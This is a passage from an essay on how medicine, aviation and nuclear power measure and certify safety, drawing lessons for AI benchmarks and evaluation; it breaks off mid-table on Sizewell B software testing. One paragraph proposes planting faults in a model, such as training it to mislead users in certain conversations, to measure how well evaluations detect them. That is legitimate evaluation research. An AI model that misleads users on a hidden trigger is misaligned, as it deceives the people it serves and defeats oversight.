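A more precise national standard would not have helped these patients, because the error arose in the hospital and was fifty times as large as an uncertainty of 0.5%. Under existing official guidance, hospitals were supposed to have a radiation physicist check the machines and their output figures at least once a month, which could have caught the error. Currie said that Exeter did not appear to have followed this guidance in full. At least four such checks should have taken place between February and July.

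Some hospitals only calculated the output, so the opposition politician Harriet Harman wanted two physicists at every hospital to measure it each month, as other hospitals already did. A cobalt source weakens at a known rate, so a physicist can predict its output from the first measurement, but if that measurement is wrong, every monthly prediction repeats the error. Currie asked the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator, to check whether hospitals were following the monthly rule and whether they needed further measures.

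The overdoses at Exeter were easier to notice than underdoses would have been, because too much radiation causes visible burns. According to the British Medical Journal article, many radiotherapists wondered after Exeter whether some patients were systematically getting too little. The article's title reports a dose error that lasted ten years.

Paperwork offers only limited protection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes a hospital where nobody checked a cobalt machine's output for 22 months and 426 patients received significant overdoses. When investigators asked for records, the physicist produced ten forged calibration documents. The agency's recommendations include an independent check of the physicist's work.

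In a postal audit, an outside laboratory mails a hospital small detectors that record the radiation they receive. The hospital gives them a dose it believes to be, say, 2 gray and mails them back, and the laboratory measures the actual dose. Exeter's error would have shown up as 2.5 gray, far outside the usual tolerance of 5%. The audit tests every step up to the beam at once, so it can catch a mistake whether it came from the meter, the arithmetic or the physicist.

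The IAEA started its postal audit service in 1966, more than twenty years before Exeter. The programme it runs with the World Health Organization has since checked over 8,000 irradiations, according to *Assessment of dose reliability in radiotherapy practices in Türkiye*, and by 2017 organisations in 39 countries ran their own audits. These totals measure how widely hospitals use the audits, but not how many overdoses they prevented.

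Laboratories that share a measurement standard can still disagree over what counts as a pass, because their written rules for using it differ. *Remote beam output audits*, which compared several audit groups, found that some round the ratio of measured to stated dose to two decimal places before applying the 5% limit, while others do not. A hospital with a ratio of 0.947 passes with the first kind of group and fails with the second.

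Radiotherapy therefore supports the demand for a common reference. Hospitals benefit from it mainly because an outsider can use it to find their mistakes, which is slightly different from the reason its supporters usually give. For AI, this suggests that a set of reference cases would do more good if independent testers used it to check developers' results than if developers only cited it in their reports.

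### An accurate device that misses low oxygen

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines light through it and estimates how much oxygen the arterial blood carries. Manufacturers have a good reference for checking these estimates, since a laboratory can measure the oxygen in a blood sample directly. They usually test the device on a group of volunteers and summarise the errors in one number, the square root of the average squared error.

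The overall error depends on who the volunteers are. Suppose the permitted error is 3 percentage points, and a manufacturer tests eight people with light skin and two with dark skin. The typical error is 2 points for the first group, but for the second the device always reads 4 points too high. The overall error is √(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 4²), or about 2.5 points, so the device passes. With five people in each group, the same device, checked against the same reference, would have an overall error of about 3.2 points and fail.

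If a pulse oximeter reads 4 points too high, a patient whose blood oxygen is 87% shows as 91%, and staff may see no need for treatment. A 2020 study in the New England Journal of Medicine compared oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements and found that the devices missed low oxygen more often in Black patients than in White patients. Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare* cites the study as background to later reforms.

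Pulse oximeters' trouble with darker skin was first reported nearly 40 years ago, according to a commentary by Lipnick and colleagues summarised in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended, but did not require, that manufacturers test the devices on people with a range of skin tones. Researchers led from Johns Hopkins University later searched the FDA's published summaries of the oximeters it had cleared for sale. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any term for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation, Sleep Review reports. Some manufacturers may have tested a mixed group without mentioning it, so the search is a more reliable measure of disclosure than of testing.

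The FDA proposed stricter advice in January 2025. Its *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends both laboratory and clinical tests and gives skin pigmentation as a reason for the change. An appendix covers printed colour charts for the Monk scale, a way of classifying skin tones. Manufacturers whose existing devices perform equally well across skin tones could submit the evidence with a new label, and the agency would generally review the submission within 30 days.

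The agency expected to finish the revision in 2025, according to Van Alstin's *FDA issues proposed guidance for improving reliability of pulse oximeters*, but in April 2026 it was still a draft marked "Not for implementation". Even the final version would contain only recommendations, and it would not apply to oximeters sold for sport or general wellness. Lipnick and colleagues welcome the draft but warn that it could have unintended harmful effects unless the agency refines it.

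Oximeters are a strong counterexample to the idea that a common reference is enough. The blood measurement was sound, and manufacturers could meet the accuracy requirement honestly. The problem came from the choice of people to test and the decision to merge their errors into one figure. Supporters of standards can rightly answer that researchers needed the same blood measurement to prove the bias. But doctors had reported the problem decades earlier, so weak rules about using measurements caused more of the delay than a lack of measurements did. An AI benchmark with one overall score can hide a similar failure, for instance if an assistant gives safe answers in English and dangerous ones in a language that makes up 2% of the test.

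### Software that makers must assume will fail

IEC 62304, the main international standard for software in medical devices, is a documentary standard that sets out how manufacturers should develop and maintain that software. It has three safety classes, based on the worst injury that could result rather than on failure rates. According to LDRA, a maker of software testing tools, no injury is possible in class A, an injury is possible but not a serious one in class B, and someone could die or be seriously hurt in class C. The higher the class, the more work the standard requires.

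To choose the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, rather than estimate how often it fails. The wording since a 2015 amendment is "Probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1", as quoted by the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers. If a fault in an infusion pump's software could deliver a fatal dose, the manufacturer can't use ten years without a fault to justify a class lower than C. It may be able to justify a lower class by adding protection outside the software, such as a valve that physically limits the flow.

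The assumption applies only to choosing the class. The Johner Institute wants manufacturers to estimate the real probability of software defects when they assess a device's overall risk, so it had objected to a passage in the original 2006 text and welcomes its removal. The amended text, which is still current, states that no known method can guarantee complete safety for any kind of software. IntuitionLabs, a software company, reports that a second edition is at the design stage and may have two levels of rigour. The standards body has abandoned an earlier draft.

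This approach fits the argument that very rare failures can't be measured. A manufacturer needs to know what could go wrong and how badly it could hurt someone, but not how often it will happen. The drawback is that the class doesn't show whether the extra work succeeds. Two class C pumps may differ greatly in how often they injure patients, and only reports from hospitals would show the difference. The method would also sort AI systems poorly. A general-purpose assistant that people ask about drug doses would belong in class C from the start, and so would every later version, whether safer or more dangerous.

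## Aviation: whether failure-rate targets rest on measurement

Manufacturers of medical devices can choose a safety class for their software without estimating how often it fails. Aircraft manufacturers do calculate failure rates for much of their equipment, but engineers measure only some of the quantities an aircraft's safety depends on. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours has nevertheless become a model for people who want numerical limits for AI. Levy and Perl take it as proof that highly complex systems can have verifiable safety thresholds.

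| Question | How aviation answers it |
|---|---|
| How far off is an altimeter? | Measurement in flight, with independent equipment |
| How small a crack will an inspector find? | Measurement, on parts with known cracks |
| How often will two backup channels fail together? | Calculation from the failure rates of parts |
| How often will software go wrong? | No figure, but stricter development where a failure would be worse |
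| How often will pilots respond wrongly to a failure? | No figure, and an assumption that they cope if the task is reasonable |

### Where one in a billion came from

The limit goes back to Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells the story in an appendix to its guidance for manufacturers, which engineers know as AC 25.1309-1B (FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024)). In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that 10% of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They concluded that such faults should cause less than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and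 gave each an equal share:

1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

Only the first of these numbers is close to a measurement, and it is an order-of-magnitude estimate. If an aircraft had 1,000 such failure conditions instead of 100, each exactly at the limit, together they would cause one accident per million hours, which was the original estimate for all causes combined.

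The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers since. A manufacturer first judges how bad each failure would be, and that severity determines the limit on how often the failure may occur.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
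| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The limits are deliberately loose because data on part failures are rarely precise. A calculated rate of three in a billion can still pass as "on the order of" one in a billion. Even with a low calculated rate, no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, and the FAA does not accept a calculation if experience shows that the failure can happen. The agency adds that the figures are not its goals for accident rates.

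Failure-rate targets would make poor forecasts of accidents. Suppose a thousand aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. One failure condition exactly at the catastrophic limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that time, which fits the FAA's description of a failure not expected in the lifetime of the whole fleet, but a hundred such conditions would cause about nine accidents.

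For some equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead of probabilities. It could not define scenarios in which to calculate the reliability of escape slides and emergency lights, because so many things can lead to an evacuation.

### Multiplying failure rates

To calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure, engineers often draw a fault tree. They start from the accident and work down to the failures of individual parts that could cause it. They add the probabilities (if these are small) where any one of several failures would be enough, and multiply them where all the failures have to happen together.

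Suppose an aircraft has two flight-control channels and can fly on either one. Each fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate that a manufacturer can realistically measure. If both channels work at the start of a one-hour flight and fail independently, the chance of losing both is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the limit.

If one channel failure in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other channel, such as a leak that soaks both, the total rises by 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸. The system is then about a hundred times as likely to fail as first calculated, and exceeds the limit by a factor of ten. To meet the limit, fewer than one failure in 11,000 may have a shared cause. As with the warehouse truck and its guard, confirming this by counting failures would take about as long as testing the whole system directly.

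Hidden faults are a separate problem for the calculation. If the second channel can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics check it every 100 hours, it is out of order 0.05% of the time on average. The chance that the first channel fails while the second is out of order is then 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, so mechanics would have to check the second channel every 20 hours to meet the limit.

The FAA warns manufacturers that independence between failures "may not exist in the practical sense". Its guidance describes studies in which engineers check each zone of the aircraft for equipment that one fire or maintenance mistake could disable together, and look for shared power supplies and sensors. These studies can reveal shared causes of failure, but they do not measure how often the causes they miss occur. Flocks of birds are a familiar shared cause, because they can hit several engines at once.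 In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of an Airbus A320 over New York, and the pilots landed it on the Hudson River.

Even the figures for single parts depend on how closely a test resembles real flight. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) describes how engineers test engines by firing dead birds into them from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but specialists still argue about the right species, number and speed. Engineers can measure a bird's speed accurately and still not know whether it is the right speed to test.

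### Software without a failure rate

Software fails when it meets a situation that its developers handled wrongly, rather than by wearing out as a pump does. A complex system can meet too many situations to test them all. The FAA therefore accepts "development assurance", a planned series of checks meant to find mistakes in the requirements, the design and the code. The worse the possible effect of a malfunction, the more rigorous these checks must be.

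The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, has five levels, from A for software that could cause a catastrophe to E for software with no effect on safety. The levels differ partly in how thoroughly tests must exercise the code. For example, a program might reverse the engines' thrust if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. At level C, one test that triggers the reversal is enough. At level B, the tests must also include a case that does not trigger it. At level A, they must show that each condition affects the result by itself, which takes three tests: lever pulled on the ground, lever pulled in the air, and lever not pulled on the ground.

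More thorough tests probably catch more mistakes, but nobody can say how many fewer failures per hour level A software has than level C. DO-178C states that a level does not imply a failure rate, so engineers cannot use the level as a failure rate in a fault tree. This weakens Levy and Perl's parallel. They describe DO-178 as requiring a "measurable demonstration" that a system will work, and alongside this they mention the limit of one in a billion for flight control. That limit applies to the flight-control function as a whole, and meeting the standard does not show that the software inside meets the limit.

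Navaie draws the more modest lesson from aviation that the evidence for a safety claim should be stricter the more severe and irreversible the failure would be. AI developers could follow this principle without knowing any failure rates, but it does not specify how much evidence is enough.

### Halving the distance between aircraft

Air traffic control provides a much better example of a target that rests on measurement. Until 2002, controllers in Europe kept aircraft at high altitude 2,000 feet apart vertically. They then reduced the distance to 1,000 feet, which raised the number of cruising levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet from 7 to 13.

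An altimeter calculates height from air pressure, sensed through small openings in the aircraft's side. If a dent nearby disturbs the airflow, the reading can be wrong without anyone on board noticing. The FAA's *ASE Monitoring* illustrates this with an aircraft that appears to be level at 35,000 feet but has an altimeter error of 600 feet, twice the acceptable amount. Controllers and other aircraft's collision-avoidance systems rely on the same reading, so they also place the aircraft at 35,000 feet. In a fault tree, the failures of all these safeguards would share a cause.

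Only independent equipment can reveal such an error. EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic agency, set up the world's first wide-area network for monitoring aircraft heights. *Altimetry System Error* calls being able to measure true heights in normal operation crucial to the safety case for the change. In the United States, airlines could carry a special GPS unit on one flight and have its data analysed afterwards. The FAA set August 2025 as the end of its support for these units, according to its *NAARMO RVSM Monitoring Methods*, and US airlines can now request results based on the position signals that aircraft already broadcast.

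Monitoring matters because a few bad altimeters can account for nearly all the risk. If height errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 feet, the combined error of two aircraft has a standard deviation of 113 feet. Two aircraft, each 50 feet tall, that pass directly over each other at levels 1,000 feet apart would collide only if their combined error brought them at least 950 feet closer. That is more than eight standard deviations, and the chance of it is about 2 in 10¹⁷.

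Now suppose that one aircraft in 10,000 has an altimeter that is 600 feet off. If the error is towards the other aircraft, the gap shrinks to 400 feet and the chance of a collision rises to about one in 1,000. Averaged over all pairs of aircraft, the chance is about one in ten million per pass, several billion times as high as before. An engineer who measured a few hundred aircraft and fitted a bell curve would probably miss this risk.

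The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has a target of no more than five fatal accidents per billion flight hours from mid-air collisions en route, which EUROCONTROL cites in its guidance on such targets. In one example, an aircraft would just meet the target if it passed directly over or under another once every 20 hours. The collision rate is still calculated using a model of the traffic, but it is most sensitive to an error measured in feet, which equipment can detect in a single flight, long before a collision.

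This is the strongest support in aviation for measuring first. In mid-1981, about twenty years before the European change, the FAA started collecting data on how well aircraft keep their height, according to ICAO (2002). Regional agencies still monitor altimeters to verify that the target is met, according to an FAA notice to operators. A crew with a perfect altimeter may still climb past its assigned level, so ICAO's *Large height deviation (LHD) in RVSM airspace* also counts overshoots of more than 300 feet.

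The measurements mainly made room for more traffic, by allowing a vertical separation of 1,000 feet instead of 2,000. The smaller distance is inherently riskier, and controllers had used the larger one without knowing every aircraft's true height. The *Singapore Consensus* expects better measurement in AI to allow smaller safety margins in the same way. A developer who can't yet measure a risk well could keep a larger margin, provided somebody knows roughly how large it has to be.

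### Finding cracks

Engineers can directly test how well inspectors find fatigue cracks. A crack in an aircraft's skin grows a little each time the cabin pressure rises and falls, and inspectors have to find it before it reaches a dangerous length. To measure an inspection's *probability of detection*, engineers give inspectors parts with cracks of known length, mixed with sound parts, and count how many cracks they find. A common requirement is to detect 90% of cracks of a given length, with 95% confidence. An inspector who finds 29 out of 29 cracks just meets it, because someone with a true detection rate of 90% would find all 29 only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹).

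Engineers can use the result to decide how often to inspect. If a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from that length to a dangerous one, and the airline inspects every 4,000 flights, inspectors have three chances to find it. The chance of missing it every time is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. But this multiplication again assumes that the inspections are independent, and a layer of sealant that hides the crack once will probably hide it all three times.

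Conditions in service can also differ from those in the trial. In 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its cabin roof in flight, and a flight attendant died. Small cracks at many rivets had joined up. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses the case to argue that some accidents are unavoidable because they come from mistaken beliefs built into the tests and calculations. The 2017 paper mentions a combination of rivet pattern, manufacturing flaws and damp, salty air. A detection rate for single cracks gives little evidence of how well inspectors would recognise that combination.

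AI testers could copy the crack trials by planting known faults in a model and counting how many an evaluation finds. For example, they could train the model to mislead users in certain conversations. The measured detection rate would apply only to faults that resemble the planted ones, but many evaluations currently have no measured rate.

Calibration has a more routine role in maintenance, where US rules require repair stations to calibrate the tools and test equipment they use to judge whether a part is fit to fly. The calibration must meet a standard that the FAA accepts, which in practice often means a traceable chain to a national institute. A calibrated torque wrench helps a worker tighten a bolt correctly, but it doesn't ensure that the bolt is fitted. In January 2024, a Boeing 737 MAX 9 lost a door plug, a section of its fuselage, shortly after take-off from Portland. Downer's *What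 Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* reports that crucial bolts appeared to be missing.

### Learning from long service

Airliners are extremely safe, even though nobody can test them for billions of hours. Downer cites a calculation that a traveller would have to take a random flight every day for 19,000 years to be more likely than not to die in a crash. That is about one chance in ten million per flight.

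Downer attributes this safety to experience more than to calculation, an explanation developed at length in the book *Rational Accidents*. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, and airlines fly large numbers of nearly identical aircraft for decades. Investigators study failures closely, and engineers correct what they find. For example, airliners have rounded windows because the corners of square ones caused cracks that destroyed two de Havilland Comets in the 1950s. When a new model arrives, the regulator considers how its predecessors performed and whether the changes could make it less safe. On this account, the figures presented as predictions in certification documents are closer to an insurer's estimates, which are based on past records.

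Concorde is Downer's main counterexample. It was a radically new design, and its 14 aircraft made only about 50,000 flights. It had no fatal accident until July 2000, when one crashed after take-off from Paris. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. But a single crash is weak evidence, because it is compatible with any true fatal accident rate between about one in 9,000 flights and one in two million.

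Service records can only show so much about ordinary airliners too. If a fleet of a thousand aircraft flies 90 million hours without a particular failure, that record rules out only failure rates above about one in 30 million hours. Service records can therefore confirm that airliners meet the original British goal of less than one systems-related accident in ten million hours, but not that each separate failure occurs less than once in a billion hours.

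Downer reports replies from two historians of engineering. Walter Vincenti argued that engineers look for what is useful rather than what is certain, and Edward Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time." Downer answers that claiming a failure rate of one in a billion means claiming near certainty, so small doubts about a test matter far more than usual.

A better reply is that airliners have changed greatly without becoming less safe. Computers now translate the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces, and composites have replaced much of the metal. Downer points out that military aircraft had already used both technologies for decades. But he also writes that military aircraft are orders of magnitude less reliable than airliners, so their record can't have shown that either technology was safe enough for passengers. Unless the industry was lucky, tests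 and analysis must have supplied some of the missing evidence. For example, a fault tree can reveal that one broken wire would disable both of a system's redundant channels, even if every failure rate in the tree is wrong by a factor of ten.

The FAA's position is also closer to Downer's than the certification paperwork suggests. The agency describes the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement, and says it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. Both accounts make aviation's limit harder to transfer to AI. A company that replaces its model every few months discards much of its service record each time, and it would have to show that the new model resembles the old one in the ways relevant to safety.

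### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX seemed to have an excellent service record, since earlier 737s had been flying for almost fifty years. Two of the new aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX had a new software function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. In both crashes that sensor was wrong, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

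The long record of earlier 737s could not cover a function they did not have. Downer attributes the crashes to avoidable design shortcomings and a company culture that had deteriorated. He also concedes that regulators can never fully define what counts as a light modification of an existing design. This is a serious problem for relying on experience, because someone has to decide how much of the old record still applies.

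Levy and Perl claim that no commercial aircraft crash on record has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. Given the two MCAS crashes, the claim holds only if "failure" is defined narrowly. MCAS did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were dangerous. In the FAA's terms, a mistake in the requirements is an "error", which may cause a failure but isn't one itself. Both accidents would be included in a count of crashes that certified software helped to cause. The count of zero is therefore better evidence of how well programmers follow their requirements than of how safe the software is.

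The most important step in the safety analysis was a judgement about pilots. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract it. Major failures are allowed up to once in 100,000 hours, and the ban on catastrophic single failures does not apply to them, so MCAS could rely on one sensor. If a sensor gives the software false readings once in 100,000 hours and pilots fail to recover one time in ten, the aircraft would crash once in a million hours. That is a thousand times the catastrophic limit, even if the sensor is as reliable as its manufacturer measured.

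US accident investigators later found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator without reproducing the false sensor reading and the many alarms it set off. In 2020, Congress passed a law to reform aircraft certification. The revised AC 25.1309 accordingly emphasises that manufacturers should document certain failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them. But the FAA still does not consider it feasible to put a probability on pilots' errors.

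## Nuclear power: from measuring doses to calculating accident risk

Nuclear engineers, unlike the FAA, assign a probability to operators' errors and combine it with many other figures to calculate how often a reactor's core will suffer serious damage. The answer may be once in 100,000 years, which is too rare to check by observing the plant. Workers' radiation doses at the same plant are much easier to check, because laboratories can measure them against a shared reference.

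### Radium, dose and badges

In the early 1900s, physicists and hospitals had no common way to compare radium samples. In 1911, Marie Curie sealed about 22 milligrams of pure radium chloride in a glass tube. The next year an international committee compared it with samples from Vienna, found close agreement and adopted Curie's tube as the international standard. Other countries received secondary standards, as laboratories had earlier received copies of the standard ohm.

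The tube helped people measure how much radium they had, but doctors needed to know how much radiation reached the body. Many judged this by how red the skin became. The first agreed unit, the roentgen of 1928, was based on the electric charge that X-rays release in air. Today's unit, the gray, measures the energy the body absorbs, and one gray is one joule per kilogram. For radiation protection, specialists multiply the dose in grays by a factor for the type of radiation (1 for X-rays, 20 for alpha particles) to get a dose in sieverts. An international commission chooses these factors from biological evidence, so a dose in sieverts depends on a judgement about harm as well as a measurement of energy.

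Radiation workers had some protection before there was a unit for measuring dose. In 1921 a British committee recommended lead screens, shorter working hours and long holidays. Its members knew that radiation injured people and that lead stopped much of it, which was enough to justify these precautions. But without a unit they couldn't set a dose limit or check whether a worker had exceeded it. US rules now limit most radiation workers to 50 millisieverts a year.

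Many workers wear a badge that records their radiation dose, and a specialist firm reads it. In trials at the University of Michigan in the late 1970s, many of these firms reported doses too far from the true ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked for an accreditation programme, and NIST set one up in the early 1980s. In such a programme, testers give badges a known dose and the firm must work out what it was. The NRC's rule, in eCFR's *§ 20.1501 General* (1991), now requires plants and other licensees to use an accredited firm for most badges that need processing. The firm must also be approved for the type of radiation closest to the wearer's exposure.

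That second condition matters because a badge may read one kind of radiation well and another badly. Passmore (2023) warns buyers that accreditation doesn't extend to kinds of radiation the firm was not tested on, and reports that the NRC had noticed licensees using unsuitable badges. The US Department of Energy has its own accreditation programme for its sites, but the programme does not evaluate whether a site's badges measure doses accurately in the workplace (DOE, 2025). Accreditation is therefore good evidence that a firm can read a badge, but weaker evidence that a particular worker's recorded dose is right.

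### Finding flaws in reactor steel

A reactor's pressure vessel has no backup, so inspectors use ultrasound to search its thick steel for cracks. From the 1970s, an international series of trials called PISC tested how well these inspections worked. Teams from several countries inspected steel blocks with deliberate flaws, and the organisers later cut up the blocks to establish what flaws they actually contained.

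In the first trials, teams that followed the procedure in the American engineering code missed many serious flaws. Some teams that used other techniques on the same steel did much better. The code's procedure was a documentary standard, and inspectors could comply with it fully and still miss a dangerous crack. Later rounds used more realistic flaws and confirmed that some techniques worked well, but that results depended heavily on the technique and the kind of flaw.

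The American code later began requiring inspectors to demonstrate their performance on test pieces with known flaws, and European countries developed a similar qualification system. The PISC trials are good evidence for putting measurement first, because nobody could have discovered the procedure's weakness by reading it. The trials also needed very little metrology, since the reference was a block of steel that could be cut open and checked for flaws.

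### How engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown

A probabilistic risk assessment begins with a list of initiating events, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. For each one, engineers draw an event tree, which branches at every safety system depending on whether it works. They calculate the chance of failure at each branch with a fault tree, as aircraft engineers do. Then they multiply the figures along each path and add up the results for all the paths that end with a damaged core. EDF Energy describes this method for the UK EPR, the reactor design for Hinkley Point C in England, and gives the result as a core damage frequency per reactor per year.

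Suppose a reactor loses its outside power supply once in 20 years and needs at least one of two diesel generators to keep its cooling pumps running. Each generator fails to start one time in 50. If 5% of these failures have a cause that disables both generators, the chance of losing both is (0.95 × 0.02)² + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.0014.

| Step | Figure | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power fails | Once in 20 years | Records of power cuts |
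| Neither generator starts | 1 in 735 | Start-up tests, and a judgement about shared causes |
| Nobody restores power before the core overheats | 1 in 10 | Records, and a judgement about the operators |
| Core damage by this path | Once in about 150,000 years | Multiplication |

Engineers can measure how often generators fail to start, because plants test them regularly. The 5% is much less certain. If it is 1%, the answer becomes once in about 340,000 years, and if it is 10%, the answer becomes once in 86,000 years.

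In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, a British study group lists other weak points (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998). It says that people's mistakes, the effects of good management, design faults and omissions from a specification are all hard to quantify meaningfully. The group still values the calculation as a check that no single kind of accident contributes far more than its share of the total risk. For that purpose, the relative sizes of the figures matter more than the total.

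### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

In 1975 the NRC published the first full assessment of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen. The team analysed two American reactors and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The study's summary for the general public compared the danger from a hundred reactors with that from meteorites.

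The NRC then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group supported the method and wanted regulators to use it more. But the group could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, and it judged that their error bounds were "greatly understated". In metrological terms, the study had reported a result with the wrong uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

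Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. A lamp in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, so the operators thought the valve was shut. They misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though little radiation reached the public.

The accident seemed to support the study's ranking of dangers, although one meltdown could neither confirm nor refute its estimate of one in 20,000 years. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk. Afterwards, the industry and the NRC took such assessments much more seriously.

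In 1986 the NRC adopted numerical safety goals. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit came to about 5 in 10 million a year. A similar goal applies to cancer. Nobody can observe whether a plant meets these goals, so the NRC relies on calculations. A common benchmark is a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 years.

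Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, the NRC uses the calculations more cautiously, to judge changes to a plant. The agency treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per year as very small. It may accept an increase of up to one in 100,000 per year if the plant's total is below one in 10,000, and normally refuses anything larger. The operator must also show that the plant keeps adequate safety margins and several layers of protection, whatever the calculated risk. Fixed thresholds appeal to a distrusted agency for the reason Porter described in the case of dams and canals.

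Suppose the operator of the example plant wants to test the generators every three months instead of every month. As with the smoke alarm, less frequent testing raises the chance of failure, here to about 3 in 50 for each generator. The core damage frequency would rise from 0.7 to 3.1 in 100,000 per year, an increase more than twice what the guide normally allows.

A difference of this kind can be right even when the total is badly wrong. The engineers might, for example, have forgotten about a flood that would submerge both generators and cut off outside power for days. The flood would do this however often workers tested the generators, so the calculated increase would still be almost right. But if such a flood comes once in 1,000 years, the core is about 150 times as likely to melt as the engineers calculated.

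### Calculated and observed meltdowns

In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami flooded most of its emergency generators. Three reactor cores melted. By then the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and two had already melted down, at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. People could now compare this record with the calculated risks, but the result depends on how they count meltdowns.

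| What is counted | Meltdowns | Reactor-years per meltdown | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is one in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, every reactor | 5 | 2,900 | 0.1% |
| World, Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 4,800 | 4% |
| United States only | 1 | 3,600 | 16% |

The first row treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent, which they were not, so its 0.1% exaggerates the evidence. The second row still suggests that reactors have melted more often than once in 20,000 reactor-years. The American record alone is compatible with Rasmussen's estimate.

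Defenders of the calculations object that the comparison mixes very different reactors. Rasmussen's team studied two American reactors, and nobody had claimed that their figure applied to Chernobyl, a Soviet design with serious faults. Operators also improved their plants after each accident, so the old record may overstate today's risk. And people tend to make the comparison just after an accident, when the recorded rate is highest. There has since been no other meltdown, and the cumulative total has passed 20,000 reactor-years, which brings the second row to about one in 7,000.

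The objection about design is much weaker for Fukushima, whose boiling-water reactors were of an American design closely related to one of the two that Rasmussen's team had analysed. The main difference was the tsunami. The 1975 study had judged that earthquakes and floods added little to the risk, and many later assessments left them out or treated them separately. A critic can also point out that someone can find a reason to discount any accident, such as the design, the site or the operators. If analysts accept every such reason, no accident record could ever show that their risk estimates are too low.

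The comparison is a poor test of the figure for any one plant, since a modern reactor on high ground may well be safer than average. It is much better evidence against treating the total as a measurement. The Fukushima meltdowns came from an initiating event and a shared cause of failure. An assessment covers such things only if its makers think to include them, so more precise data on generators would not have helped.

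### Sizewell B: choosing a number that engineers can test

Sizewell B was the first British reactor to rely on computers for its main protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. To complete their risk assessment, its designers needed a failure probability for the software, and they had a realistic chance of measuring one.

Welbourne's *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* explains where reliability requirements for nuclear protection systems come from. Regulators typically want releases of radioactive material to occur less than about once in a million years. Some faults, such as a loss of the water supply to the boilers, can happen up to ten times a year, so the protection must fail in fewer than one in ten million cases. Engineers can't justify such a figure for a single system, because its redundant parts can share a cause of failure.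 For example, all four channels of the main protection system at Sizewell B ran the same software.

The designers therefore added a second system without computers. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the required probability of failure on demand was one in 1,000 for the main system and one in 10,000 for the backup. If the two fail independently, both fail on one demand in ten million. The backup covered only the more likely faults, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1989). For a rarer fault, the main system could be enough on its own. If the fault occurs once in 1,000 years and the main system fails one time in 1,000, the reactor goes unprotected once in a million years.

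The Independent reported that members of the government's advisory committee on nuclear safety feared that such complex software would contain undetected design faults and that the backup would not be enough. The British Computer Society made a similar complaint in an open letter and suggested upgrading the backup. The advisory committee later set up the study group that Littlewood chaired.

The regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, had concluded in 1991 that one in 10,000 was the best anyone could claim for such software, and only after a very demanding examination. It considered one in 100,000 impractical to demonstrate. Direct testing leads to a similar limit, because each simulated emergency at Sizewell B took about five minutes.

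| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands needed for 99% confidence | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
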